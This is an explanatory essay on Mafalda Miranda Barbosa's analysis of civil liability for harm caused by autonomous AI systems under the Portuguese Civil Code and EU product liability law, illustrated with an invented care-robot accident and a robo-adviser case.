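# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa on AI Harms and the Portuguese Civil Code

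## Portuguese liability law and the problem of autonomous machines

Mafalda Miranda Barbosa is a Portuguese scholar of civil liability, the part of private law that governs when one person must compensate another for harm. In 2024 she was an associate professor at the Faculty of Law of the University of Coimbra. Her writings on artificial intelligence (AI) include an article on automated investment advice, *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil* (2020); a book with a chapter on liability, *Inteligência artificial. Entre a utopia e a distopia*; and an article on European and Brazilian AI regulation, *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (2024).

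Barbosa asks whether a person harmed by an autonomous machine can obtain compensation under existing Portuguese law, and from whom. In the 2020 article the machine is a robo-adviser, a platform that collects information about a client online and then recommends investments or makes them automatically. Barbosa finds that the existing rules cover many cases, because the machine's error often results from someone's carelessness. They don't cover harm that comes from the machine's normal autonomous operation when everybody involved took proper care. She concludes that the legislature has to create new forms of strict liability for those cases. Strict liability, which Portuguese lawyers call liability for risk, is a duty to compensate without fault. She was still arguing for this in 2024, when she wrote that European lawmakers had designed their rules as if people could control the risks of autonomous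 systems, although much of what an algorithm does autonomously is beyond their control.

During the Industrial Revolution, factory machines caused harm even when the people in charge of them had done nothing wrong. Jurists responded by widening strict liability, though they kept it an exception. Barbosa thinks that machines that can learn and make their own decisions put lawyers in a similar position.

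### What a claimant has to prove

Some victims can rely on a contract. A client who pays a bank for advice can sue the bank for performing badly, and the law then presumes that the bank was at fault. A pedestrian or a neighbour usually has no contract with anyone responsible for the machine, and has to use the general rule in article 483 of the Portuguese Civil Code, the *Código Civil*. Under article 483(1), a person who intentionally or carelessly infringes another's right unlawfully, or breaches a legal provision meant to protect others' interests, must compensate the victim for the resulting damage. Lawyers divide this rule into five requirements, all of which must be met for a claim to succeed: an act, unlawfulness, fault, damage and a causal link.

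The act must be a person's. Under article 486, an omission counts only if a statute or a legal transaction, such as a contract, imposed a duty to act. This matters for machines because the complaint against an owner will often be that he failed to install an update or supervise the machine, for example.

Fault means either intention or carelessness. The standard of care in article 487 of the *Código Civil* is that of the *bom pai de família*, the "good father of a family", in the circumstances of the case; English-speaking lawyers would say a reasonable person. The victim must prove fault unless a statute presumes it. If the defendant was only careless, article 494 allows the court to award less than the full damage, in view of the degree of fault and the financial situation of both sides.

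Unlawfulness is a separate requirement from fault. Fault is a judgement of blame on the defendant, while unlawfulness depends on which interest he harmed or which rule he broke. French law combines the two in the concept of *faute*, but the Portuguese Code separates them, following a model that the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering proposed in the nineteenth century. Barbosa explains in her chapter of *Novos desafios da responsabilidade civil* (2019), which she edited with Nelson Rosenvald and Francisco Muniz, that carelessness alone is never enough, because unlawfulness objectively limits which claims can succeed.

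A claim can meet the unlawfulness requirement in two main ways. The first is to show that the defendant infringed a right that holds against everyone, such as ownership, a patent or copyright, or a personality right such as bodily integrity. A creditor's right to payment does not normally qualify, because it binds only the debtor, although several Portuguese authors disagree. The second is to show that the defendant breached a protective provision, a legal rule meant to protect a class of people against a type of harm. Barbosa's chapter sets out the tests for this that her fellow jurist Sinde Monteiro took from German law. The rule must prohibit some conduct and aim to protect particular people or groups, not only the community at large. The victim must also have suffered the kind of harm, through the kind of danger, that the rule was meant to prevent. Barbosa also counts abuse of a right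 as a form of unlawfulness, though Portuguese authors differ on this classification.

The filter mostly excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. A robo-adviser's bad recommendation causes this kind of loss, since the client loses money but suffers no injury or property damage. Similarly, under Article 485 of the *Código Civil*, a person who merely gives advice is not liable for it, even when negligent. The exceptions are that he accepted responsibility for the damage, that he had a legal duty to advise and did so negligently or with intent to harm, or that his conduct was a crime.

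Barbosa gives two reasons for the law's reluctance to compensate purely economic losses. Economic interests are so interconnected that one small mistake can set off a chain of losses out of all proportion to the blame, and people who compete in a market are free to damage each other's economic interests. She finds these reasons better than the common justification that money matters less than people and things. She accepts that people come first, but in a modern economy a bare financial interest can be worth more than a piece of land. Since her two reasons do not apply equally to every case, she thinks jurists may look for legal grounds to compensate such losses where leaving them uncompensated would be shocking, so long as they do not circumvent the system. Investors need such a ground, unlike a person injured by a robot, and she finds one in the Portuguese Securities Code, whose rules on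 the conduct of financial intermediaries she treats as protective provisions.

The fourth requirement is damage, which covers financial harm as well as pain or distress serious enough to deserve the law's protection. The requirement of a causal link comes from article 483(1), which limits compensation to damage resulting from the infringement or breach. Barbosa wants to replace this requirement with what she calls imputation, a legal judgement that a harm belongs to the area of risk for which someone is responsible.

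Under article 483(2) of the *Código Civil*, a duty to compensate without fault exists only in the cases that the law specifies. The code lists a few of these cases, including the liability of a person who entrusts a task to another, and liability for animals, vehicles, and electricity and gas installations. It does not list robots or software. A victim who cannot show fault, or rely on a presumption of it, therefore has to bring the machine under one of these headings or under another statute. Only the legislature can create new headings, even if a judge considers the machine dangerous.

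### How AI strains the requirements

Barbosa (2024) identifies several features of AI systems that make these requirements hard to apply. The first is connectivity. The systems work in networks, so a connection can fail and outsiders can break in. She takes two examples from a 2020 European Commission document. Iceland had reported a children's smartwatch whose location system strangers could use to reach the child wearing it. Germany had reported a car whose radio software had security gaps that could give third parties access to the vehicle's controls. Neither report described an accident. If an attacker did crash such a car, the causal link would be hard to establish, because the harm would result from the attacker's act, the gap in the radio software and perhaps the carmaker's decision to connect the radio to the controls.

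Autonomy causes the most serious problem, which concerns fault. A system that learns and can decide beyond its initial programming may work quite differently after a year of use than on the day of sale. Barbosa argues that if it then does harm, one cannot say at first sight that the user was careless, and it is also difficult to connect the harm to any person's conduct. She adds a philosophical reason to expect errors, which is that the machine processes enormous quantities of data without access to the meaning of the signs it handles and is therefore prone to distortions. Her legal argument does not depend on this claim, because even a machine that understood everything would create the same difficulty for article 483 if a careful owner could not foresee what it would do.

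AI systems also depend on data, and inaccurate data lead to bad results. The programmer and the user may both lack full control over where the data come from, which weakens the case that either was at fault. Barbosa emphasizes the causal link most. She calls the system an ecosystem in which it is usually impossible to tell what caused a distortion or harm. Several businesses cooperate to keep it running, users download applications onto the product and may alter it, and the corrupted data may come from another AI system.

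Opacity makes every one of these problems worse. Barbosa, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell and other writers, distinguishes three kinds. Corporate opacity arises when companies keep their algorithms secret to protect their business. It makes fault especially hard to prove, because the company holds the documents that could reveal a careless design or a skipped test. Cognitive opacity is the inability of ordinary people to understand how an algorithm works and the language it uses. A victim who lacks this understanding may not know what to allege against whom, which makes both fault and the causal link harder to prove. Technical opacity comes with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Even the programmers cannot spell out how the software reached a decision, so the causal link is harder to prove, and hiring an expert witness may not solve the problem. On Barbosa's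 reading, the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act reduce cognitive opacity, but the Act also recognises trade secrets as worthy of protection, and no legal duty can simply remove technical opacity.

Autonomous machines pose little difficulty for the requirements of unlawfulness and damage, at least when the harm is physical. A broken arm is damage and an infringement of bodily integrity, whether the machine was a simple winch or a robot that learned to lift on its own.

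Lawyers disagree about how seriously autonomous machines strain liability law. F. Patrick Hubbard, whom Barbosa discusses, argues that current doctrines can deal with robots, including driverless cars. Curtis Karnow's argument, which she also discusses, implies that this is true only of simpler robots, because traditional liability law is unsuited to the nonlinear and unpredictable behaviour of genuinely autonomous ones. The European Parliament leaned towards Karnow's side in a 2017 resolution, reasoning that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be regarded as mere tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. The disagreement is about how often machines cause harm that no careful person could have anticipated. Barbosa takes a position between the two. She keeps liability for fault wherever someone neglected an update, programmed badly or left a system vulnerable to hackers, and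 wants a new rule for the remaining cases. She relies on legal analysis rather than accident statistics to show that such cases exist, so she doesn't establish how common they are.

### An illustration: the care robot

An invented case will help test each rule. An elderly man owns a care robot that helps him out of his chair and carries things around his flat. One company built the robot, another wrote its control software, and a third supplied the recordings of human movement used to train the software. The programming was correct, and nobody has found an error in the recordings. The owner has installed every update and supervises the robot as the instructions require. Nobody has hacked it.

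Over several months the robot adapts to the furniture and learns to make a quick turn with one arm extended, which gets a tray past the table without spilling. Nobody programmed this turn. One afternoon a neighbour visits and stands where no one usually stands. The robot turns, its arm hits her, and she falls and breaks her wrist. She has medical bills, loses two months' wages and is in pain for much longer.

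The neighbour has no contract with any of the people she might sue:

- the user, who owns the robot and had it running in his home;
- the manufacturer, which built it and put it on the market;
- the software developer, whose program made the learning possible;
- the data supplier, whose recordings shaped the way the robot moves.

She has suffered damage, and because it began with a bodily injury, her lost wages are not pure economic loss. If more than one of the four is liable, article 497 of the *Código Civil* makes them jointly liable, and she can claim the whole sum from any of them. But it is hard to find a rule that makes even one of them liable, because each seems to have done what a careful person would do. Under article 498, her claim normally expires three years after she learns that she has a right to compensation, and the period runs even if she does not know who is responsible.

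## Fault, presumed fault and causation

Many AI accidents begin with ordinary carelessness, and the general rule in article 483 can deal with those. Barbosa's examples include missed updates, bad programming, weak security, and a firm that fails to monitor the algorithm it relies on or leads a client to enter wrong information. In each case, the victim can identify something a careful person would have done differently.

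A manufacturer can also be careless after the sale. Barbosa (2021), in *Dos expert systems aos data systems AI*, pointed to Decree-Law 69/2005, which required producers to stay informed about their products' risks and to warn consumers or recall the products where necessary. A producer that breached this duty was liable under the general rules on fault. If the maker of the care robot had ignored complaints about other robots swinging their arms, the neighbour could rely on that omission. In the example, though, nobody omitted anything, so the neighbour needs a rule under which the court presumes fault and a defendant who cannot disprove it.

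### Presumed fault under article 493

Article 493 of the *Código Civil* reverses the burden of proving fault in two situations. Paragraph 1 applies to a person who has a thing in his power and a duty to watch over it. He is liable for the damage it causes unless he proves that he was not at fault, or that the damage would have happened even without his fault. Paragraph 2 applies to a person who causes damage through an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. He is liable unless he proves that he took every precaution the circumstances required to prevent the damage.

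The owner of the care robot has a good defence under paragraph 1. He can produce the update log and show that he supervised the robot as the instructions required. Even if he had missed an update, he could still prove that the arm would have hit the neighbour anyway, for example because the update only affected the robot's voice.

Paragraph 2 is harder on the owner. The neighbour could argue that he should have paused the robot whenever he had visitors. He would reply that the instructions did not recommend this and that the robot had never touched anyone before. Barbosa accepts that a user can rebut the presumption under either paragraph if he took all due care and the harm came from the machine's normal autonomous operation. But in an article on environmental harm, *Causalidade alternativa incerta e responsabilidade ambiental*, Barbosa (2023) describes the proof under paragraph 2 as particularly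 difficult. A demanding judge could therefore hold a fairly careful owner liable, so much depends on whether paragraph 2 applies to him.

Portuguese scholars disagree about how much the court should presume under paragraph 2. Some limit the presumption to fault. Henrique Sousa Antunes adds causation, and António Menezes Cordeiro adds both causation and unlawfulness, which brings the rule close to the French *faute*. Barbosa agrees with Menezes Cordeiro. She reasons that a person who creates a special danger must take every measure to protect others, and abuses his freedom of action if he does not. The neighbour can show unlawfulness from her broken wrist, so the presumption of causation is the part that helps her. A victim with a purely economic loss would also need the presumption of unlawfulness.

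### Whether using AI is a dangerous activity

The code does not define a dangerous activity, so judges decide case by case. Barbosa asks whether experience shows that the activity has a strong tendency to cause harm. The danger has to exceed the normal risks of modern life, and a victim's personal fears do not count. In her 2020 article, Barbosa treats the robot as a possible source of danger under the words "means used". Paragraph 2 could then cover harmless tasks done with a dangerous machine.

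A September 2019 ruling of the Lisbon Court of Appeal points the other way, although it did not involve AI. A 63-year-old man had caught legionnaires' disease in an outbreak around Vila Franca de Xira in November 2014. The authorities counted 336 infections and ten deaths, and traced the bacteria to a cooling tower at a fertiliser factory. The court rejected the man's appeal and held that running such towers was not a dangerous activity, because a person's chance of catching the disease was only about one in 100,000. It added that any danger came from poor use or maintenance of the equipment, not from the activity itself.

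Barbosa thinks the claimant might have won, depending on the evidence. The court had found no legal rule in force at the time that required the factory to control the bacteria. She replies that duties to protect others can exist without a written rule, and that a company does not automatically meet them by hiring a maintenance contractor.

The court's statistical argument would weaken the neighbour's case if care robots rarely injure anyone. Its argument about maintenance would strengthen her case, because the robot that injured her was well maintained and the danger lay in the way it learns. A robot that moves around a small flat and is strong enough to lift a man is a plausible candidate for paragraph 2, but most software is not. It would therefore be a mistake to classify "using AI" in general as dangerous or safe.

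### The robo-adviser

Suppose a client close to retirement tells a robo-adviser that she cannot afford to lose her savings. It recommends a volatile fund, and she loses a third of her money. Sinde Monteiro, whose analysis Barbosa follows, says article 485 protects advisers so that people can speak freely without the threat of excessive liability. Barbosa has in mind a newspaper columnist, or someone who encourages a friend to buy a financial product. But an investment firm usually has a contract with the client and a legal duty to advise her properly, so it falls under the exceptions to article 485.

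The Portuguese Securities Code requires the firm to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and capacity to bear losses, aims, and tolerance of risk. Without this information, the firm must not judge an investment suitable for her. Because the firm is a specialist, good faith also requires it to take more care than an ordinary reasonable person would. But if the client insists on an investment after an unfavourable assessment, she bears the risk herself.

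These duties remain the same when a machine gives the advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU supervisory body, has issued guidelines for automated advice. Under these guidelines, firms should explain how far humans are involved, detect inconsistent answers from clients and regularly test their algorithms. They should also have procedures for finding errors, and may have to suspend the service if an error is likely to lead to unsuitable recommendations. Barbosa reads the guidelines as spelling out duties that firms already have by law and contract. A firm that never tested how its algorithm treats cautious clients would therefore risk being found in breach of those duties.

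Two presumptions of fault help the client. Under article 799 of the *Código Civil*, the court presumes that a party who performs a contract badly is at fault. Under article 304-A of the Securities Code, financial intermediaries must compensate anyone they harm by breaching the duties that govern their business. The court presumes their fault if the damage arose in a contractual or pre-contractual relationship, or if they breached a duty to inform. The client still has to prove the breach.

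The firm can rebut both presumptions by showing that it took the care the law requires. In the contractual claim, it would have to prove that it supervised the robo-adviser and gave the client the explanations that good faith requires. Barbosa regards the robo-adviser as the firm's instrument, so the court judges only the firm's own conduct. She writes that the client may get nothing if the algorithm contains no errors, the information is complete, and the firm has guarded against mistakes by the client, but the system still learns to make a bad recommendation. The recommendation may well be unsuitable, but the firm can show that it was not to blame.

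Barbosa finds the same gap in data protection law. Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a presumption of fault, which many authors extend to causation. The organisation responsible for processing the data can rebut this presumption by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. For example, a bank's algorithm might refuse credit to people who often search online for help with unpaid debts. If the algorithm worked normally and the bank breached no duty, a claim based on fault fails.

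### Duties under the AI Act

A victim could avoid some of these difficulties by pointing to a more specific duty that someone breached. The EU's AI Act contains many such duties. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use training data of adequate quality, design the systems so that people can supervise them effectively, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Businesses that use these systems must follow the instructions, monitor the systems, and assign competent people to supervise them.

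Barbosa suggests that some of these rules may be protective provisions under article 483, which would make a breach unlawful. She adds that the court could then presume fault from the breach, as Portuguese authors already accept for protective provisions in general. She excludes duties owed to public authorities. A rule on human supervision, for example, aims to protect the people near the machine, whereas a duty to send documents to a regulator on request does not protect them as directly.

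Under the AI Act, the authorities presume in certain cases that a system complies with the requirements, for instance if the provider has followed recognised technical standards. Barbosa finds it unclear how far a victim can rebut this presumption in a claim for damages, and she leaves the question open. If the victim can't rebut it, the claim could fail because of the provider's paperwork, before the court looks at how the system behaved.

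The Act would not help the neighbour against the owner of the care robot, because its duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It could help her against the manufacturer or the software developer if the robot counts as high-risk and one of them breached a duty. However, the provider must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. These may not include the risk of an unforeseeable movement that the robot learned on its own.

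### From causation to imputation

The victim must also connect the breach to her injury. Lawyers traditionally ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct, and whether conduct of that kind is apt to produce such harm. Barbosa rejects this approach for civil liability in general, and thinks its weakness is particularly clear with AI. Her alternative, imputation, has three steps.

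The court first defines the defendant's sphere of risk. A person who designs, supplies or runs an AI system has duties towards the people it may affect. If he breaches one of them and thereby increases the risk, his responsibility for protecting others becomes liability for what happens to them. Where the legislature has imposed strict liability, it has already defined the sphere, and the court does not need to find a breach.

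The court then asks whether the harm falls within the sphere. When liability depends on fault, the sphere includes every injury that the defendant could have avoided by performing the duty, as long as the duty was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Barbosa insists that this is a judgement about the purpose of the duty, so the victim does not have to show that performing it would *probably* have prevented the injury.

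Finally, the court compares the defendant's sphere with those of the victim and third parties, and with the general risks of life. The victim may have contributed to her own injury or been unusually vulnerable. If a third party intervened, the court asks whether the defendant's duty existed to prevent that intervention.

Suppose the owner of the care robot ignored a security update and a hacker made the robot strike the neighbour. The owner breached a duty, and the update could have prevented the injury. The hacker acted deliberately, but the update was meant to keep hackers out, so his intervention does not release the owner. The court can hold both liable for the whole damage. If the neighbour had grabbed the moving arm as a joke, the injury would fall at least partly within her own sphere of risk, which would reduce or exclude the owner's liability.

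Even with imputation, the victim still has to show that the algorithm played a part in the events, and Barbosa concedes that opacity can make this difficult. The neighbour can show it easily because the robot's arm hit her, but a rejected loan applicant may not know whether an algorithm or a bank clerk made the decision. Imputation also doesn't help the victim against a careful defendant, because liability for fault requires a breached duty from which to build the sphere.

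### The proposed AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed another way to ease the burden of proof. Under article 4 of its proposed AI Liability Directive, national courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The defendant had to have breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, and it had to be reasonably likely that this breach had influenced the system. The claimant also had to prove that the output or failure had led to the damage. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

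For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found that proving causation was excessively difficult for the claimant.

Barbosa objects that if the claimant must prove that the output led to the damage, it is unclear what is left for the court to presume. This seems too harsh, because the proposal divided the causal chain into two links, from the fault to the output and from the output to the damage. The presumption covered the first, which is usually harder to prove. The neighbour knows that the arm hit her, but she would struggle to show that careless programming made it move that way.

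Her other, stronger criticism is that the Commission combined the question of what harm a duty is meant to prevent with the question of how likely it is that the breach influenced the machine. On Barbosa's approach, the answer to the first question should settle the matter. The Commission's test of likelihood brought back the factual inquiry that opacity makes so difficult, and making the presumption rebuttable let the defendant reopen it. She also notes that the proposal did not deal with the spheres of risk of victims and third parties.

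Barbosa discussed the proposal over some 25 pages in the 2024 edition of her book. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Portuguese courts therefore have to resolve these problems of causation without the proposed directive's presumption.

### When nobody can identify the cause

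The hardest problem arises when several people were careless and nobody can tell whose carelessness caused the harm. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that the care robot's software developer released code without proper tests, the manufacturer sent out a faulty update, and the data supplier delivered mislabelled recordings. Any of these failures could have caused the dangerous turn, and the experts cannot say which did.

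Under the traditional Portuguese view, the neighbour loses against all three. Vaz Serra, Pereira Coelho and Menezes Cordeiro refuse to apply article 497, the rule on joint liability, to such cases. That article presupposes that several people are each responsible for the damage, but here the victim cannot establish a causal link to any of them. João Calvão da Silva disagrees. Writing about DES, a drug made by several companies, he argued that the court should presume that each possible producer caused the harm unless it proves otherwise. Barbosa also cites Paulo Mota Pinto and Manuel Carneiro da Frada against the traditional view.

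Barbosa defends joint liability, and her AI example is an injury that may come from the initial programming, later updates or the data. The injury falls within each company's sphere of risk. A company can avoid liability by proving either that the injury did not result from the risk it is responsible for or that it did not result from any breach of duty. She argues that this places the burden of technical opacity on those who control the system. It should also reduce corporate opacity, since a company that wants to clear itself has a reason to disclose how its product works.

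The obvious objection is that a company may have to pay for an injury it did not cause. If only one of the three failures caused the turn, the neighbour can recover full compensation from a company whose mistake had no effect on her. The code gives this objection some support. Article 342 requires claimants to prove the facts on which their right depends, and article 563 limits compensation to damage that the victim would probably not have suffered but for the injury. The word "probably" is hard to reconcile with a theory that dispenses with probability. However, article 563 can be read as covering only the losses that follow from an injury, such as the neighbour's lost wages, and not who must answer for the injury itself.

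Barbosa replies that the traditional view unjustly rewards wrongdoers. Each company breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of injury, and each would escape liability merely because another company had been careless too. She also rejects a theory that would hold the defendants liable for making the cause impossible to prove, because it would stretch the code's rules on evidence too far and give the victim only a share of the loss, based on probabilities.

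Her reply is convincing for companies that were careless and hold the technical records. It is weaker for the data supplier, which may have no access to the robot's software or logs and so can't realistically clear itself. Under article 497, a company that pays can recover contributions from the others according to their fault and its consequences, and all are presumed equally at fault. But if the other two are insolvent, the data supplier bears the whole loss, even if its recordings had nothing to do with the turn.

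## Producer liability for defective AI

When everyone took proper care, a victim cannot recover damages under the rules on fault or presumed fault, but may be able to under producer liability, which is strict. The producer liability rules are in Decree-Law 383/89, the Governo de Portugal's *Responsabilidade objectiva do produtor* (1989), which implemented a European directive of 1985. Under article 1, producers must compensate people for damage caused by defects in the products they put into circulation, even if they were not at fault. The victim needs no contract with the producer, so the neighbour injured by the care robot can use these rules. But she has to show that the robot was defective, and Barbosa doubts that a robot is defective merely because it learned to do something harmful.

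### Who is a producer, and whether software is a product

Under article 2, the producer is the manufacturer of a finished product, a component or a raw material. A company that puts its own name or brand on the product also counts as a producer, as does a business that imports it into the European Community for sale or rental. If the victim cannot identify the producer or importer, she can sue the supplier, unless the supplier names one of them or its own supplier within three months of her written request.

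A Portuguese appeal court applied the branding rule in a case about a fireplace, reported on the case-law site jurisprudencia.pt. The defendant had put its logo on the instruction manual and named no other producer, so the court treated it as the producer and held it liable for incomplete or incorrect safety instructions. This may not have been the final ruling in the case.

Barbosa has no doubt that hardware manufacturers and software programmers can be producers. The neighbour could therefore sue the robot's manufacturer and the software developer, as the maker of a component. The owner is not a producer. The data supplier's position is doubtful, because its recordings helped to train the software but may not be part of the finished robot.

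Software must also be a product, which article 3 defines as any movable thing, even one that forms part of another thing. João Calvão da Silva argued in 1999 that software qualifies, and Barbosa agrees. She relies on Carlos Mota Pinto's definition of a thing in civil law, under which it must exist separately, be capable of exclusive appropriation by one person, and be able to serve human needs or interests. None of these conditions requires a physical object. A robot meets them easily, although it would cease to be a thing if the legislature made it a legal person, which Barbosa opposes.

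She is less certain about the boundary between products and services, which is often hard to draw in digital settings. A client who uses a robo-adviser through a website may be receiving a service from the investment firm, which Decree-Law 383/89 would not cover because it applies only to products.

### Autonomy and the concept of defect

Under article 4, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people can legitimately expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, how people might reasonably use it, and when it entered circulation. A product is not defective merely because someone later markets a better one.

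Barbosa recognises that AI systems can be defective in many ways. A robot may have a design defect if it is badly programmed, lacks safety buttons or sensors, or has software that outsiders can interfere with too easily. It has a manufacturing defect if a production error makes it differ from its design. Missing instructions, warnings or advice about precautions can also make it defective. She stresses that the law does not require absolute safety, but users must be able to know what risks they are taking.

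These defects can lead to full compensation even when someone else contributed to the accident. If poor security allowed a hacker to take control of the care robot, article 7 would prevent the manufacturer from reducing its liability by blaming the hacker.

Producer liability is difficult to apply when a robot's programming is sound and the factory built it as planned. Barbosa, citing Andrea Bertolini, regards autonomous behaviour as intrinsic to such a robot, not as a sign of a defect. Reis (2024), in *As Pegadas da Inteligência Artificial nos Caminhos da Responsabilidade Civil*, contrasts this with older systems, in which a programmer writes every instruction and programming errors are always attributable to that person.

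Manuel Felício, whom Barbosa quotes, raises the same problem for automated cars. He asks whether producers should have to pay for rare errors that will occur however advanced the technology becomes. He also asks whether they should be liable for what a car has learned on the road, since it may then react in ways its original program did not define.

On Barbosa's reading, the neighbour would probably lose, because the manufacturer wanted the robot to adapt to the flat and the turn that injured her resulted from that adaptation. But article 4 depends on the safety people can expect, so it does not require a programming error. A visitor can reasonably expect that a robot designed for an elderly man's home will not knock her over. Even if the manufacturer intended the robot to learn, it may not have had a good reason to leave the kinds of movement and their speed unlimited.

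If the robot had no sensor to detect a person in its arm's path, it would have one of the defects Barbosa lists. The neighbour could also argue that the instructions should have told the owner to pause the robot when he had visitors. The gap Barbosa identifies is therefore narrower than it first appears, because it includes only accidents that happen even though the robot had all the safeguards and warnings that people could legitimately expect.

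### Undetectable and later defects

The neighbour could prove a defect and still lose, because article 5 gives the producer several defences. One covers development risks, which are defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not reveal when the producer put the product into circulation. The 1985 directive allowed member states to make producers liable for these risks. The Portuguese government chose not to, explaining in the preamble to the decree-law that it did not want to burden producers too heavily.

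The producer also has a defence if it proves that it is reasonable to accept, in the circumstances, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. In a judgment of 16 October 2003, summarised by the London research institute BIICL, a Portuguese court held that the law presumes the defect existed at that time. Another judgment on jurisprudencia.pt likewise requires the victim to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and the producer to persuade the court that the defect probably arose later.

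Barbosa thinks both defences could defeat claims about AI. Because the technology develops quickly and a system keeps learning, a defect may be impossible to detect before the sale, or the product may become unsafe only afterwards. The care robot's manufacturer could show that the robot did not yet make the dangerous turn when it left the factory.

If the court treats the turn itself as the defect, then the defect appeared months after the sale, and perhaps no test could have revealed it. But the court could instead describe the defect as the software's lack of a safe limit on the movements the robot could learn, which existed from the first day. Franco (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil no Setor da Saúde*, writes that nobody can predict with certainty how a deep-learning system will behave when given data unlike its training data. A manufacturer could cite this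 to show that the turn was unforeseeable. The neighbour could reply that engineers who know they cannot predict a robot's movements have a reason to limit them. Treating the missing limit as the defect seems better, because article 4 concerns the safety of the product as a whole, but Portuguese courts would have to accept this description.

### Losses that the decree-law excludes

Article 8 covers damage from death or personal injury. It also covers damage to property other than the defective product, but only if people normally use that kind of property privately and the victim mainly used it that way. Under article 9, a victim can recover only the part of the property damage above €500. The neighbour's medical bills and lost wages follow from her broken wrist, so they qualify. If the robot had also smashed a laptop that she used mainly for work, she could not claim for the laptop under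 the decree-law.

The robo-adviser's client cannot claim under the decree-law, because her loss is purely economic. Barbosa adds that the requirement of private use might also cause problems for investors. Henrique Sousa Antunes has examined which losses producers should compensate in the digital age, but Barbosa thinks even a broader concept of damage would face the usual objections to compensating pure economic loss.

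These limits apply only to producer liability. Article 13 preserves claims on other grounds, so a victim can still rely on fault to recover the cost of a work laptop.

### The new directive and its application in Portugal

In October 2024 the EU adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) to replace the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it in national law. In early December 2026 it was unclear whether Portugal had adopted a law to do so.

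The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, which the European Parliament summarised in *Liability for defective products* (2024), was "after 9 December 2026". The old directive still applied only to products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

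If the manufacturer placed the care robot on the market before 9 December 2026, Decree-Law 383/89 governs the neighbour's claim no matter when the robot injures her. A victim can sue up to ten years after the producer put the product into circulation, so Portuguese courts will continue to apply the old rules into the 2030s.

If Portugal misses the deadline, victims will not be able to enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. Under general EU law, Portuguese courts would have to interpret existing legislation in line with the directive as far as possible. They could easily treat software as a movable thing, as Barbosa already does, but would find it much harder to apply the new presumptions of defect, because the existing decree-law does not contain them.

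### Which gaps the directive closes

Software is now clearly a product, because article 4 of the directive expressly includes it. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The distinction between products and services remains, but it matters less because a digital service now counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. For example, if the care robot needed an online mapping service to move around, the manufacturer would be liable for a defect in that service, provided it had authorised the connection. Components can also be intangible, which helps the neighbour's claim against the data supplier, but she would still have to show that the recordings were integrated into the robot or connected to it.

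The directive also narrows the gap for autonomous behaviour. Under article 7, the court must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product, so a manufacturer can no longer answer a claim simply by saying that the robot was supposed to learn. The EU's lawmakers add in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This strongly supports the neighbour's claim, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and the articles still require a defect. If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect and met all legal safety requirements, she would get no compensation.

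Manufacturers of connected products largely lose the defence that the defect arose after the sale. Under article 11, a manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, or to the lack of an update needed for safety, and the software or update was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The care robot's owner had installed every update, so the manufacturer evidently could supply them. The manufacturer might argue that the robot's experience in the flat caused the defect, not the software, but the robot stores what it learns in its software. Manufacturers can still use the defence for machines that learn offline and that they cannot update.

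The European Union kept the development risk defence, so a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period now includes the time when the manufacturer retains control of the product, so a company that can update its robots appears to lose the defence once new research reveals the defect. Article 18 also allows member states to abolish the defence for specific product categories if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Portugal could do this for care robots, but it would have to notify the European Commission first and might have to wait up to six months.

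The rules on evidence are probably the greatest practical improvement. If the neighbour presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records and the robot's logs. The court must consider trade secrets, which it can protect by restricting how the parties use the documents. Disclosure reduces the corporate opacity that Barbosa describes, but it does less about technical opacity, since the logs may not show why the robot learned the turn.

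Article 10 therefore adds several presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk in question;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The neighbour would argue that hitting a visitor is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer would reply that the robot did what it had learned to do. If the neighbour loses that argument, she can use another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because of technical or scientific complexity. She would have to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court would then presume it. If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court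 also presumes causation.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. Barbosa's criticism of the withdrawn AI Liability Directive also applies here, because claimants who rely on technical complexity must still argue about probabilities. But they do not have to show that anyone breached a duty of care, so these presumptions are more useful to the neighbour than the ones in that proposal.

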